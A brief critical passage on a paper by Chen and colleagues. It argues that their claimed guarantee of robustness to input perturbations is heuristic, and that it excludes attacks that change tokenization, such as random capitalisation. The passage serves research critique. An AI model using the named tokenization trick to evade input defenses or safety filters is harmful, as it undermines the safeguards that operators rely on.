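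Chen and colleagues describe this in their abstract as a guarantee of robustness to input perturbations, but in the paper they call their analysis of inputs heuristic. They expect only a small fraction of token substitutions, such as replacing a word with the same word preceded by a space, to have a negligible effect. They exclude attacks that substantially change the number of tokens or how the text is divided into them, although an attacker can make such changes by capitalising letters at random.
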